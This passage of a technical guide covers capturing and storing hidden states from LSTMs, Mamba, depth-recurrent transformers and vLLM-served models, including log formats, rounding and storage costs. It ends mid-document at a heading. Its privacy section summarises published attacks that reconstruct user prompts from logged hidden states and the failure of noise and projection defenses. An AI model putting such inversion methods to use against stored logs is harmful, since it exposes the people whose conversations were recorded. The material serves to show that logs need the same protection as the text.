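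Looping over the time steps is slow. In the thread on retrieving all time steps, one user looped over a GRU on sequences of 30 items and found that the loss stayed the same but the run took about ten times as long. Another user gives the same ratio for an LSTM, 10 seconds against 1 for a sequence of 1,000 items, apparently as an illustration. These figures are informal, and the slowdown will depend on the hardware and the size of the network. The first user's code saved only the GRU's output at each step, which a single ordinary call would have returned.

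NeuralHydrology is a Python library for predicting river flow. To keep training fast, its *CustomLSTM* tutorial trains the standard PyTorch LSTM, then copies the weights into a much slower custom version that returns the hidden state, the cell state and all four gates at every step. Both models return an output named `c_n`, but it covers only the last step in the PyTorch model and every step in the custom one. For a batch of 1,000 sequences, each 365 days long, its shape is (1000, 1, 20) in the PyTorch model and (1000, 365, 20) in the custom model.

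The tutorial checks that the two models' predictions agree to a tolerance of 0.00001. A stricter check would compare their hidden states at every step, which is possible because the fast model returns those as `lstm_output`.

### Hooking a cell

Some models already loop over cells, and a hook can record them without changing their code. The loop calls the cell once per time step, and the hook runs on every call, according to PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* documentation. A user in *Using register_forward_hook for recurrent networks* asks whether a hook on an `LSTMCell` would capture only the last step, but it would capture all of them.

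The user would be right, however, if the hook stored its result in a dictionary under the module's name, as the transformer hook in the previous section did. Each step would then overwrite the one before. That hook would also keep only `output[0]`, which for an LSTM cell is the hidden state without the cell state. A hook for a cell needs to append both:

```python
steps = []

def on_step(module, inputs, output):
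    h, c = output
    steps.append((h.detach().clone(), c.detach().clone()))

handle = model.cell.register_forward_hook(on_step)
```

The user has to empty the list before each new sequence. A hook can also record the incoming state, but by default it receives only positional arguments. If the model's code calls `cell(x, hx=state)`, `inputs` contains `x` but not the incoming state.

### Splitting a stack into single layers

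For a network with several layers, there is a faster way to get the missing hidden states. Layer 2 needs nothing from layer 1 except its hidden states, so layer 1 can process the whole sequence before layer 2 starts. Each layer can then be its own one-layer `nn.LSTM`, whose `output` contains its hidden states at every step:

```python
layers = []
for k in range(lstm.num_layers):
    size = lstm.input_size if k == 0 else lstm.hidden_size
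    one = nn.LSTM(size, lstm.hidden_size).eval()
    for p in ("weight_ih", "weight_hh", "bias_ih", "bias_hh"):
        getattr(one, f"{p}_l0").data.copy_(getattr(lstm, f"{p}_l{k}").data)
    layers.append(one)

y, per_layer = x, []
with torch.no_grad():
    for one in layers:
        y, _ = one(y)
        per_layer.append(y)

torch.allclose(per_layer[-1], output, atol=1e-5)
```

This takes two calls for the example network instead of the loop's 100, and each call still uses the fused kernel on a GPU. The last line checks the copy against the original network.

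In training, `nn.LSTM` can also apply dropout between layers. The split version has none, so it matches the original only in evaluation mode. It still returns cell states only for the last step.

### Recovering the gates and cell states afterwards

For a standard LSTM, the user can calculate the missing cell states from the log. In the LSTM equations, the gates and candidate values at step t depend only on x(t) and h(t−1). Once the run is over, both are known for every t, so one set of matrix products gives all the gates at all steps. The cell states then follow from c(t) = f(t)c(t−1) + i(t)g(t), starting from the initial cell state:

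```python
@torch.no_grad()
def recover(one, x, h, h0, c0):
    prev = torch.cat([h0[None], h[:-1]])       # h(t-1) for every t
    z = (x @ one.weight_ih_l0.T + one.bias_ih_l0
         + prev @ one.weight_hh_l0.T + one.bias_hh_l0)
    i, f, g, o = z.chunk(4, dim=-1)            # the order PyTorch uses
    i, f, g, o = i.sigmoid(), f.sigmoid(), g.tanh(), o.sigmoid()

    c, cs = c0, []
    for t in range(len(x)):
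        c = f[t] * c + i[t] * g[t]
        cs.append(c)
    return i, f, g, o, torch.stack(cs)

zero = torch.zeros(1, 20)
i, f, g, o, c = recover(layers[1], per_layer[0], per_layer[1], zero, zero)
```

The last line recovers layer 2, whose inputs are layer 1's hidden states. The method still needs a loop, but the loop only multiplies and adds entry by entry, after all the matrix products have been computed. The method also saves space, since a log with the hidden state, the cell state and the four gate vectors (counting the candidate values) is six times the size of one with hidden states alone.

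For example, suppose an LSTM has a single unit and no biases. The log contains x(t) = 1 and h(t−1) = 0.5, and the previous recovery step gave c(t−1) = 0.8.

| Quantity | Weighted sum | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Input gate i | 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 1 | sigmoid(1) = 0.7311 |
| Forget gate f | 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 | sigmoid(2) = 0.8808 |
| Candidate g | −1 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | tanh(−0.5) = −0.4621 |
| Output gate o | 1 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0 | sigmoid(0) = 0.5 |

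The new cell value is 0.8808 × 0.8 + 0.7311 × (−0.4621) = 0.3668. The hidden value should then be 0.5 × tanh(0.3668) = 0.1756, which the user can compare with the logged h(t). The user can do this at every step and can also compare the final cell value with `c_n`.

Most of the rounding error comes from the logged hidden states. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, a value between 0.5 and 1 can be off by up to 0.002. Suppose the true value of h(t−1) was 0.5015 and it was logged as 0.5. The true cell value would be 0.3678, so the recovered value would be too low by 0.001. Smaller errors come from the matrix products, because the fused kernel may add the terms in a different order.

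These errors carry forward because each step multiplies the existing error by the forget gate and adds a new one. If the new errors all have size e and the same sign, the total approaches 10e with a constant forget gate of 0.9 and 100e with a gate of 0.99. If their signs are random, the errors mostly cancel, and the typical totals are about 2.3e and 7e, respectively. The errors never spread to the gates, because the gates at each step are computed from the logged hidden state, not the recovered cell state.

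The same arithmetic applies if nobody saved the initial cell state. After 100 steps with a forget gate of 0.9, only 0.003% of an error in the starting value remains. With a gate of 0.99, 37% remains, so the recovered values could be badly wrong for units with a long memory.

Solving h(t) = o(t) tanh(c(t)) for c(t) cannot always replace knowing the starting value. In 32-bit precision, tanh(10) rounds to exactly 1, so cell values of 10 and 20 produce the same hidden value.

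Some LSTM variants have "peephole" connections, which make the gates depend on the cell state too, so the user can't compute all the gates with one set of matrix products and has to work through the steps in order. PyTorch's `proj_size` option shrinks the hidden state with an extra matrix. This doesn't affect the recovery, but the user has to apply that matrix before comparing the result with the logged h(t).

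A GRU has no cell state to recover, but its gates can be calculated in the same way, provided the formula matches the software. According to its *GRU* documentation, PyTorch applies the reset gate after multiplying the old hidden state by its weight matrix, whereas the original paper applied the gate first. Suppose the old state is (0.5, 0.8), the reset gate is (1, 0), and the matrix swaps the two entries. PyTorch's order gives (0.8, 0) and the original order gives (0, 0.5). Using the wrong formula would produce the wrong candidate values without raising an error.

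### Starting states and resets

A hand-written loop keeps the last hidden state in its variable until someone resets it to PyTorch's default starting state, so a second sequence can accidentally start from the first one's final state. The scalar network in the first section ended at 0.180. If the same inputs run again without a reset, the first state is tanh(0.5 × 0.180 + 1) = 0.797 instead of 0.762.

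The log of that second run is accurate, but the recorded states depend on both sequences. Running one sequence twice in a row and comparing the first hidden state from each run reveals the mistake.

A researcher may also carry the state over deliberately, for example when a long recording arrives in chunks. The log should then include each chunk's starting hidden and cell states, because the recovery requires both.

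### Bidirectional networks

A bidirectional network runs one recurrent network forward through the sequence and another backward, then joins their hidden states at each position. With five items, `output[0]` contains the forward state after one item and the backward state after all five, while `output[4]` contains the forward state after all five items and the backward state after one.

The last entry of `output` doesn't match `h_n`, which contains the final state of each direction. Code in the thread *BiLSTM* separates the directions and matches the backward part of `h_n` with the first position of `output`.

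Looping over the sequence one item at a time fails on bidirectional networks. The loop passes the backward network a state computed from the earlier items, but that network should start each step from a state computed from the later ones. Both layers of a stack can't be run together in one loop either, because the second layer takes the first layer's joined forward and backward states as input, and the backward states aren't ready until the first layer has reached the start of the sequence.

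Splitting the stack still works if each single-layer module is bidirectional. The code must also copy the weights whose names end in `_reverse`, and every layer after the first needs an input twice as wide. The user recovers the backward gates by taking the previous state from position t+1 instead of t−1.

### Sequences of different lengths

Padding affects recurrent networks differently from transformers because recurrent networks have no attention mask. Suppose a batch has sequences of 5, 3 and 2 items, and the user pads the short ones on the right with zeros. The forward states at the real positions are correct, but the network keeps updating its state through the padding, so `h_n` for the 2-item sequence is the state after three steps of padding. A backward network reads the padding first, which can affect its states at every real position.

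PyTorch's packed sequences solve this by leaving out the padding. For this batch, the packed data has 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 rows for the five steps, or 10 rows instead of 15. `h_n` then contains each sequence's state at its own last item, and the backward network starts from that item too.

Packing can sort the sequences by length. The source code restores the original order in `h_n` but leaves the packed output sorted, so someone who reads the packed data directly can attach states to the wrong sequences. `pad_packed_sequence` restores the original order, but by default it fills the empty positions with zeros, which are not hidden states and need to be removed before averaging.

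### Mamba and other state space models

Some newer language models are recurrent but don't use LSTMs. Mamba is a state space model, which has no attention and carries information from token to token in a fixed-size state. Each layer updates its state s(t) roughly as follows:

```
s(t) = exp( d(t) A ) * s(t-1) + d(t) B(t) u(t)
y(t) = C(t) · s(t) + D u(t)
```

Here u(t) is the layer's input after a short convolution, which mixes each position with the few before it. A and D are trained weights, and d(t), B(t) and C(t) change with the input. A gate and an output matrix then turn y(t) into the layer's contribution to the residual stream.

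The Transformers library calls the layer outputs "hidden states". According to Hugging Face's *Mamba* documentation, `output_hidden_states=True` returns the same kind of tuple as it does for a transformer. A separate object, `cache_params`, holds the recurrent state s(t), but only for the last time step.

The recurrent state is much larger than a layer output. With the library's default settings, a layer output has 768 numbers per token. The recurrent state has 16 numbers for each of 1,536 internal channels, or 24,576 in all.

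This distinction affects what a study can conclude. *The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) compared how abruptly information becomes readable in different kinds of model, and recorded two Mamba models with the standard option. That is reasonable for comparing them with transformers layer by layer, but the recordings don't contain the state that Mamba carries between tokens.

Recording s(t) is difficult because the fast version computes the whole sequence in a fused scan, which returns only the last state. Feeding in one token at a time and copying the cache after each one works, but is slow, as with an LSTM. The copy needs its own memory because the next token updates the cache in place. Without the optimized kernels, the library falls back on slower code that computes each s(t) in a Python loop. No module runs inside that loop, so a hook can't capture the state and the user has to edit the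 code.

The user can also calculate the state afterwards, from less information than an LSTM needs. A copy of the model code published with a plant-DNA model, *plant-dnamamba-4mer-H3K27ac / modeling_mamba.py*, computes d(t), B(t) and C(t) from the convolved input u(t) alone, using a module named `x_proj`. In evaluation mode, a pre-hook on that module can record u(t) for all positions. The user can then compute the other terms in parallel and build up s(t) from zero, without any logged states. The entries of A are negative, so the factor exp(d(t)A) is below 1 and rounding errors fade as they do with a forget gate. The final result should match the state in `cache_params`.

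### Depth-recurrent transformers

Huginn-3.5B is a depth-recurrent transformer, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly before it outputs a token. Rahbar describes it as having opening layers, a core block that runs 32 times by default, and closing layers. Its trace has an axis for iterations as well as for layers and positions.

The standard `output_hidden_states=True` option does not record the state at each iteration. Rahbar instead put a forward hook on the last layer of `model.transformer.core_block`, which fires once per iteration and collects up to 32 states for each input. As with an LSTM cell, the hook has to append each state to a list. If it stored them in a single dictionary slot, each iteration would overwrite the previous one, and the shape of the remaining tensor would not show that up to 31 others were missing.

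Rahbar names a different module for the hook in each of two appendices, so anyone repeating the recording should check the hook's placement by counting how many times it fires in a forward pass. With 32 iterations, a hook on the last core layer should fire 32 times, while one on an opening layer would fire once.

During generation, these calls repeat in every forward pass. In the earlier example of a 5-token prompt and 3 generated tokens, the three forward passes would make the hook fire 96 times. The first 32 tensors cover five positions each, and the other 64 cover one each. To follow one token through its iterations, the user has to group the tensors by forward pass before joining any of them.

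Users can set the number of iterations each time they run Huginn, and the last state logged after 16 iterations isn't comparable to the last one after 32. Huginn also starts its iterations from a random vector, so two recordings of the same prompt will differ unless the user fixes the random seed.

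## What must a log contain to be usable later?

An array of hidden states doesn't show which text, model or layers it came from. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, describes a nearly minimal log format. Each request produces one file with an array of token ids and an array of states arranged by position, layer and width. The command in that post saves layers 3, 18, 33 and 36 of Qwen3-8B, while the script in vLLM's *Extract Hidden States* saves layers 1, 2, 3 and 4 of the same model. For the same prompt, the two files would have identical shapes and token ids, and neither array includes the layer numbers. Without the original command, a later reader would have to guess which layers were saved.

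### The minimum record

A short record, written at the time of the run, prevents this. The one below describes the earlier example of a 5-token prompt and 3 generated tokens, with the states recorded by replay. The values are illustrative:

```json
{
  "id": "fr-0001",
  "prompt_as_sent": "The capital of France is",
  "chat_template": null,
  "token_ids": [785, 6722, 315, 9625, 374, 12095, 13, 576],
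  "prompt_length": 5,
  "position_ids": [0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7],
  "attention_mask": [1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1],

  "model": "Qwen/Qwen3-8B",
  "revision": "full commit hash",
  "adapter": null,
  "quantization": null,
  "intervention": null,

  "software": "transformers 5.10.2, torch 2.10.0, cuda 12.8",
  "gpu": "A100",
  "attention_code": "sdpa",
  "compute_format": "bfloat16",
  "stored_format": "bfloat16",

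  "capture": "replay",
  "hook_point": "input of layers[0], then outputs of layers[0] to layers[35]",
  "final_norm_applied": false,
  "state_axes": ["depth", "position", "width"],
  "state_shape": [37, 8, 4096],

  "sampling": {"do_sample": false, "max_new_tokens": 3, "seed": null},
  "logits": "top 20 per position with log-normalizer, float32"
}
```

The record takes about a kilobyte, and the array it describes takes 2.4 MB.

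The token ids are the most valuable field. If the states came from the wrong hook point, anyone with the ids and the model can rerun the text and record the right ones. The positions and mask are essential in a padded batch, though they look trivial without padding.

The user's message is only part of a chat model's input. A chat template turns the messages into a single string, adding markers and sometimes a default system prompt. Llama 3.2's template can insert the current date, so the same message can produce different tokens on different days. Gemma 3's template adds the token that marks the start of a text, according to *Fine-tune & Run Gemma 3* (Daniel and Michael, 2025), a post from the software company Unsloth. If the tokenizer also adds one, the model receives two. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) compared every model with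 and without this token and found that it plays a significant role in the Gemma family.

A few extra words in the prompt can also change the states measurably. Zhang, Li and Li (2026), in *Route-Induced Density and Stability (RIDE)*, put short prefixes such as "You are a Math Expert" in front of the same problems, with the same seeds and decoding settings. In the early and middle layers of three models, the states became slightly less sparse, meaning their size was spread more evenly over the coordinates. The typical change was 0.005 to 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, and nonsense tags of a similar form had almost no effect. A log that leaves out the system prompt could therefore mix runs that differ in this way.

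A log should record the model's revision, because the model's owner can replace the files under the same name. It should also record software versions, because two engines can produce slightly different states from the same weights. Schmitt-Ulms warns that mismatches between Transformers and vLLM can cause bugs when people train one model on another's states. The log should give the value of each setting instead of "default", because defaults change between versions.

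Replaying a text doesn't require the sampling settings, and it requires the seed only in Huginn, where the seed sets the random starting vector. But both help a reader understand how the text was generated and produce more under the same conditions.

A later user can check the log by recomputing the logits from the last state and comparing them with the logged ones, provided the logged logits come from the original run. Storing all the logits takes a lot of space. Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so its logits take 257 KB per position in a 16-bit format, almost as much as its 33 hidden states (270 KB). The 20 highest logits and their token ids take 160 bytes. Four more bytes hold the log-normalizer, the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated logits, which is enough to convert those 20 logits into exact probabilities.

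For a recurrent network, the log must contain the inputs instead of token ids, along with the initial hidden state (and cell state, for an LSTM) and every step at which the software reset the state.

A log of a mixture-of-experts model needs to include which experts each layer used for each token and with what weights. Comparing these routing choices with those from a replay shows where rounding sent a token to a different expert. The choices take little space to store. Mixtral uses 2 of 8 experts in each of its 32 layers, so with one byte for each chosen expert's number and two for its weight, they take 192 bytes per token.

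### How much space the states take

The size of a log is a simple product:

```
bytes = tokens × states per token × width × bytes per value
```

Schmitt-Ulms gives the example of an 8,192-token sequence with 4 layers of Qwen3-8B in a 16-bit format. That is 8,192 × 4 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or 268 MB. Other choices for the same model give:

| What the log keeps | Per token | 8,192 tokens | A million tokens |
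|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, 16-bit | 33 KB | 268 MB | 33 GB |
| All 37 states, 16-bit | 303 KB | 2.5 GB | 303 GB |
| All 37 states plus 36 attention outputs, 16-bit | 598 KB | 4.9 GB | 598 GB |
| All 37 states, 32-bit | 606 KB | 5.0 GB | 606 GB |

A token id takes 4 bytes, so a complete set of states is about 76,000 times the size of the text it came from. For an open model and a modest number of texts, it can take fewer resources to keep the record and replay the text when someone needs the states. But each replay requires computation, and the old model and software must still be available.

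### Logging less

Most projects can't keep everything. Here are the sizes for one 8,192-token text and the same 36-layer model:

| What the log keeps | Size | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 selected layers | 268 MB | the contributions of individual layers |
| Last token only, all layers | 303 KB | where in the text anything developed |
| One text in 100, complete | 25 MB on average | most rare cases |
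| Length (norm) of each state | 1.2 MB | direction |
| Mean over positions, all layers, 32-bit | 606 KB | order and variation within the text |
| Random projection to 128 numbers, all layers | 78 MB | the original coordinates |

If a log contains only states 3 and 18, for example, subtracting the first from the second gives the combined contribution of the 15 layers between them. It can't show whether one layer contributed most of the difference or whether two layers canceled each other out.

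The main risk in sampling requests is missing rare events. If one request in 10,000 triggers the behavior of interest, a million requests contain about 100 cases. A 1% random sample contains one of them on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. Keeping every request flagged by a filter solves this, but the log then no longer represents normal use. The log should therefore include why each request was kept.

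Norms and means take little storage, but the original states can't be recovered from them. The vectors (3, 4) and (5, 0) have the same length, and the mean of (1, −1) and (−1, 1) is zero even though neither state is. Zhang and colleagues also average over tokens, but they first cache the state of every token at every layer, so they can try a different average later. To describe a large collection of texts, it is useful to store the covariance matrix as well as the mean. The matrix records how coordinates vary together and takes 67 MB per layer at this width, however many tokens it covers.

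Random projection multiplies every state by the same random matrix to get a shorter vector. This shrinks all distances by roughly the same known factor. According to Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, projecting from d dimensions onto k multiplies the length of a randomly oriented vector by about the square root of k/d, on average. For 128 out of 4,096 dimensions, the factor is 0.177. Two states that were 10 apart end up about 1.77 apart, and dividing by 0.177 recovers the original distance with a typical error of about 6%.

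If every layer uses the same projection matrix, the difference between two projected states is the projection of their difference, so the log can still show how much each layer changed the state. But the model's output layer won't work on the 128 numbers, and neither will a probe trained on full states. The log must include the matrix itself, because the same random seed may produce a different matrix in another software version.

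### Matching the data to the question

The smallest adequate log depends on the claim it has to support. To support a claim about change across layers, a log must contain every layer at the same positions. If someone compares layer 10 at the last token with layer 20 averaged over the text, the difference could come from the layers or from the averaging. A 303 KB log can hold either all 37 states at one position or one layer at 37 positions, and only the first option can show at which layer a change occurs.

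A log must contain consecutive steps to support claims about how a hidden state changes over time. If a recurrent unit alternates between 1 and −1, a log of every second step would show a constant value. If storage is limited, it is better to keep an unbroken stretch of 100 steps than 100 steps scattered over a long sequence.

*State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) describes a model that carries a state between tokens and can process each position several times. To check that the model's states changed by more than rounding error, the researchers recorded 10 generated positions for each of 198 questions. They report storing every iteration at all 62 layers. This log suited the check well because it let them compare the same layer and position from one iteration to the next.

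### Number formats

Computers store each value with a limited number of digits. Of the two common 16-bit formats, bfloat16 covers a much larger range than float16 but keeps fewer digits.

| | bfloat16 | float16 | float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes per value | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Largest value | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 65,504 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| Spacing just above 1 | 0.0078 | 0.00098 | 0.00000012 |
| Spacing near 1,000 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.00006 |

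*bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) gives the bfloat16 spacing near a value w as 2 to the power of floor(log₂|w|) − 7. The paper is about weight updates, but the same arithmetic applies to hidden states. For 1,000, the logarithm is 9.97, which rounds down to 9, so the spacing is 2², or 4. The nearest bfloat16 values to 1,000 are 996 and 1,004, so adding 1 to 1,000 gives 1,000 again.

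If the model adds up its residual stream in bfloat16, the update of 1 is lost, and the logged states correctly show a difference of zero. If the model keeps the sum in float32 and only the log rounds it, the next layer receives a change that the log doesn't show. Logging the attention and MLP outputs directly preserves the update in both cases, because bfloat16 can represent 1 exactly. A log used to study small updates should therefore contain these outputs as well as the states.

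A few coordinates often hold large values. Owen and colleagues say a model has "massive activations" when its largest hidden value exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. The rounding error at such a coordinate can be roughly 1,000 times larger than at a typical one.

Float16's range is too small for some models' activations. Owen and colleagues ran most of their models in float16 but had to use float32 for every Gemma 3 model they tested because the activations overflowed. Daniel and Michael report the same for sizes from 1B to 27B. Software often continues after an overflow without reporting an error. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) reports that three 12B models returned NaN ("not a number") for all 1,444 log-probabilities, which a script that didn't check for NaN would have counted as wrong answers.

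Converting bfloat16 states to float16 before saving can cause overflow that did not occur in the run. People do this because NumPy has no built-in bfloat16, but any value well above 65,504 becomes infinity in float16. Converting to float32 instead is exact but doubles the size. Calling `torch.isfinite(h).all()` on the converted tensor `h` before saving catches the overflow.

A log must include the number format used in the run as well as the one used in the saved file, because the run's format changes the hidden states. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares bfloat16 and float16 runs of TinyLlama-1.1B. The distance between their hidden states grew from 0.002 at the first layer to 0.92 at the last.

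For a model with recurrent layers, the log must also record the number format in which the serving engine stores the recurrent state between tokens. Weng, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Lost in Rounding*, changed only this format in six models that combine attention with recurrence, and tested them on 590 math problems. With bfloat16 instead of float32, five of the six models wrote longer answers. Qwen3.5-9B reached the length limit on 223 problems instead of 118, and its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 70.8%.

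The cause is a small rounding error that repeats at every step. Suppose a state of 1 should decay by 0.1% per token. The new value, 0.999, is closer to 1 than to the next lower bfloat16 value, 0.996, so it rounds back to 1. The state therefore stays at 1, when it should have fallen to 0.37 after 1,000 tokens. Weng and colleagues also tried stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with probabilities that make the average correct. In four of the five affected models, this removed the extra length without using more bits.

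Rounding errors don't build up in a passive log, even if it stores its copies in bfloat16. Each copy is slightly off, but the model computes the next step from its own state, not from the copy.

### File formats

| Format | Useful for | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| safetensors | named arrays, including bfloat16; reading part of a file | no appending |
| NumPy `.npy` | a single array, readable in pieces | no built-in bfloat16 |
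| HDF5 | adding to very large arrays and reading blocks of them | a crash during writing can damage the file |
| Parquet | tables of records, norms and other small values | awkward for arrays with several dimensions |
| PyTorch `.pt` | saving arbitrary Python objects quickly | loading an untrusted file can run code |

Safetensors works well for the states, with Parquet for a searchable table of records. A safetensors file also has room for text in its header, so the record can travel with the array:

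```python
import json
from safetensors.torch import save_file

save_file({"token_ids": ids, "hidden_states": h},
          "fr-0001.safetensors",
          metadata={"record": json.dumps(record)})
```

### Why a log is as sensitive as the text

A complete log contains the token ids, so it contains the text. Deleting the ids and the prompt and keeping only the states may not make the log safe, because several groups have shown that the states can be enough to recover the text.

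In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that different prompts almost always lead to different states at the last token. The squared distance between the states for two prompts is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. They rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that give the two prompts different states. Random initial weights have probability zero of falling in the set, and they show that gradient descent doesn't move the weights into it. They also compared the states of 100,000 real prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same.

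SIPIT recovers the text from the hidden states one token at a time, relying on causal attention. The first state depends only on the first token, so an attacker with the model's weights can try different tokens until one produces a matching state. Once the first token is known, the second state depends only on the second token, and so on. SIPIT uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average, compared with more than an hour when trying tokens in random order. It also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from 4-bit versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

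To recover the input text, SIPIT needs the states at every position of one layer. Nikolaou and colleagues say that recovering it efficiently from the last token's state alone is an open problem, although Bell's summary describes SIPIT as working from that one state. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues assumes exact real numbers. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) tested the effect of rounding and found no identical states from different inputs in full precision or with 8-bit activations, and a modest number with 4-bit activations, mostly in the deeper layers. Storing states in 16 bits is therefore unlikely to prevent the text from being recovered.

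Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on GPT-2's last layer. Their method adjusts a continuous vector until it reproduces the target state, then chooses a token. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly in its standard setting and 97.5% with a longer and wider search. On a shared set of 100 prompts, the published SIPIT code recovered all 100 and was at least 27 times faster. When Słowikowski and Majewski's method chooses a wrong token, the recomputed states stop matching the logged ones, so an attacker can tell whether a recovery is correct without seeing the original prompt.

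These prompts are short, but approximate recovery works on much longer ones. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) recovered a 4,112-token medical conversation from a middle layer of Llama 3 8B, with a token F1 score of 86.88 out of 100 (the score penalizes both missing and wrongly added tokens). They also trained a second model to translate states into text, which let them attack models whose weights they didn't have. This attack reached an F1 of 81.6 on inputs of around 1,000 tokens, but it requires the attacker to collect the target model's states for their own texts.

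Bell tested the obvious defense, adding noise to the states before saving them. None of 1,536 ways of adding Gaussian noise to a single layer's last-token state gave even moderate privacy while keeping the state moderately useful to the model. The attacker in these tests knew the noise distribution and picked the matching text from a set of candidates. One type of noise stopped the attacks but made the state less useful. Dong and colleagues reached a similar result with four other defenses, including quantization and dropout.

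Random projection isn't a reliable defense either. An attacker who has the projection matrix can project the state for each candidate token and look for a match in the same way. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits of information, while 128 stored 16-bit numbers hold 2,048 bits, which is more than enough capacity to identify the token. None of these studies tested this attack.

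Logged output probabilities also need careful handling because they can reveal the input. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) reports that existing methods could not reliably reconstruct inputs from outputs, even for small models. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof of Nikolaou and colleagues to output distributions and cites trained models that often recover the input from those distributions in practice.

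Nikolaou and colleagues argue that stored hidden states should carry the same data-protection obligations as the original prompts. The log and any copies made for analysis therefore need the same access restrictions and deletion date as the text. If a user asks an operator to delete a conversation, the operator has to delete its hidden states as well.

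## Does logging slow a model down or change its output?

Copying a few vectors takes a GPU very little time. Logging becomes slow when it prevents the software from using its fastest code or fills the connection between the GPU and the rest of the computer. The slowdown often doesn't matter on a researcher's own machine, because a run that takes ten minutes instead of five still produces the log. It matters more on a server that answers many users at once, and the optimizations that make such a server fast also make its hidden states hard to copy.

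### Why serving engines resist logging

A GPU runs small programs called kernels, which the CPU normally launches one at a time. When a model generates text, each pass handles only one new token per request, so the kernels finish quickly and launching them takes a large share of the time. Serving engines reduce the launch time with CUDA graphs. A graph stores the kernels, their order and their memory addresses, and the CPU replays the whole sequence with one launch (*CoRun*, 2026). In *Serving Masked Diffusion LLMs* (2026), recording a forward pass of a 64-layer model as a graph cut the CPU's launch time from 19.4 to 10.0 milliseconds.

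According to *Breaking the Ice* (2026), vLLM records its graphs at startup by running a dummy forward pass, with a separate graph for each batch size. A Python forward hook runs during that recording, but replaying a graph doesn't call any Python code, so the log could contain states from the dummy pass and none from real requests. Moving each state to the CPU inside the hook doesn't help, because a graph can't contain any operation that makes the CPU and GPU wait for each other (*RoCoKV*, 2026).

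Setting `enforce_eager=True` in vLLM turns the graphs off. Hooks then work, but generation is slower because the CPU has to launch every kernel separately again. *OrigaMI* (2026), which presents a rival system, measured this slowdown when steering a single layer. The average time between tokens rose by 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens. Steering is an intervention, but logging with these tools breaks the graphs in the same way.

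Prefill depends less on graphs because prompts vary so much in length. *DeltaServe* (2026) describes how vLLM and SGLang, another serving engine, use graphs for the parts of prefill with stable shapes and run attention outside the graphs.

Kernel fusion can also make values harder to log. A fused kernel performs several operations together and writes only the final result to the GPU's main memory, so the intermediate values are never stored as a tensor that a hook could copy. FlashAttention, a widely used fused kernel, computes attention scores in small blocks and never stores the full set. In Qwen3-8B, storing all the scores for an 8,192-token text in a 16-bit format would take 4.3 GB for the 32 attention heads in each layer, or 155 GB for all 36 layers.

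Serving engines reserve most of the GPU's free memory for the cache of keys and values. In Qwen3-8B, the keys and values take 147 KB per token, while a full set of hidden states takes 303 KB. If the GPU had to hold both for every token, about a third as many tokens would fit in the same memory.

The states then have to move from the GPU to the host computer, usually over PCIe. A PCIe 5.0 link carries at most about 64 GB per second in each direction, whereas an H100 GPU can read its own memory at 2,000 GB per second or more. At full link speed, the complete hidden states for that 8,192-token text would take 0.04 seconds to transfer, and the attention scores would take 2.4 seconds.

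Prefix caching can leave gaps in the log. If a request begins with the same tokens as an earlier one, the engine reuses the stored keys and values and doesn't process those positions again. With a shared 1,000-token system prompt and a 50-token question, a hook may record only about 50 positions.

### vLLM's native extraction

vLLM can now save hidden states by itself. The feature reuses code for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and the large model checks them. Some draft models take the large model's hidden states as input, so vLLM already had a way to pass those states along. Schmitt-Ulms describes how the new feature adds a dummy draft model that doesn't draft anything:

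1. The user chooses which layers to save when starting the engine.
2. On each pass, vLLM sends the states from those layers to the dummy model.
3. The dummy model has an attention layer that computes no attention. It simply writes the states into its own cache, where keys and values would normally go.
4. A connector, a component that vLLM also uses to move cached keys and values elsewhere, writes the states to a file. The response to the user includes the file's path.

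A hidden state, like a cached key, belongs to one token position and depends only on the text up to that position. vLLM can therefore manage both with the same memory system, and prefix caching still works.

The states occupy GPU memory until the connector has saved them. For Qwen3-8B, saving four layers adds 33 KB to the 147 KB that each token already needs, an increase of 22%.

The first version saved only the prompt's states, and the engine had to wait while it wrote each file. Schmitt-Ulms therefore recommended generating just one token per request. vLLM's later documentation adds an option that also saves the states of generated tokens, though it is off by default:

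```python
SamplingParams(
    max_tokens=32,
    extra_args={"kv_transfer_params": {"include_output_tokens": True}},
)
```

ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* is out of date in saying that the documented feature saves only prompt tokens. The newer version also writes files in the background, with eight threads by default. A program should open the files with `load_hidden_states`, which waits for an unfinished write to complete.

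According to the later documentation, vLLM's hidden-state feature is incompatible with chunked prefill, in which the engine splits a long prompt over several passes, so chunked prefill must be turned off. Schmitt-Ulms had listed it among the features the design supports. vLLM's more recent example sets `enable_chunked_prefill=False`. Like Hugging Face's built-in option, vLLM's hidden-state feature saves only the states between layers.

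### DMI-Lib's ring buffer

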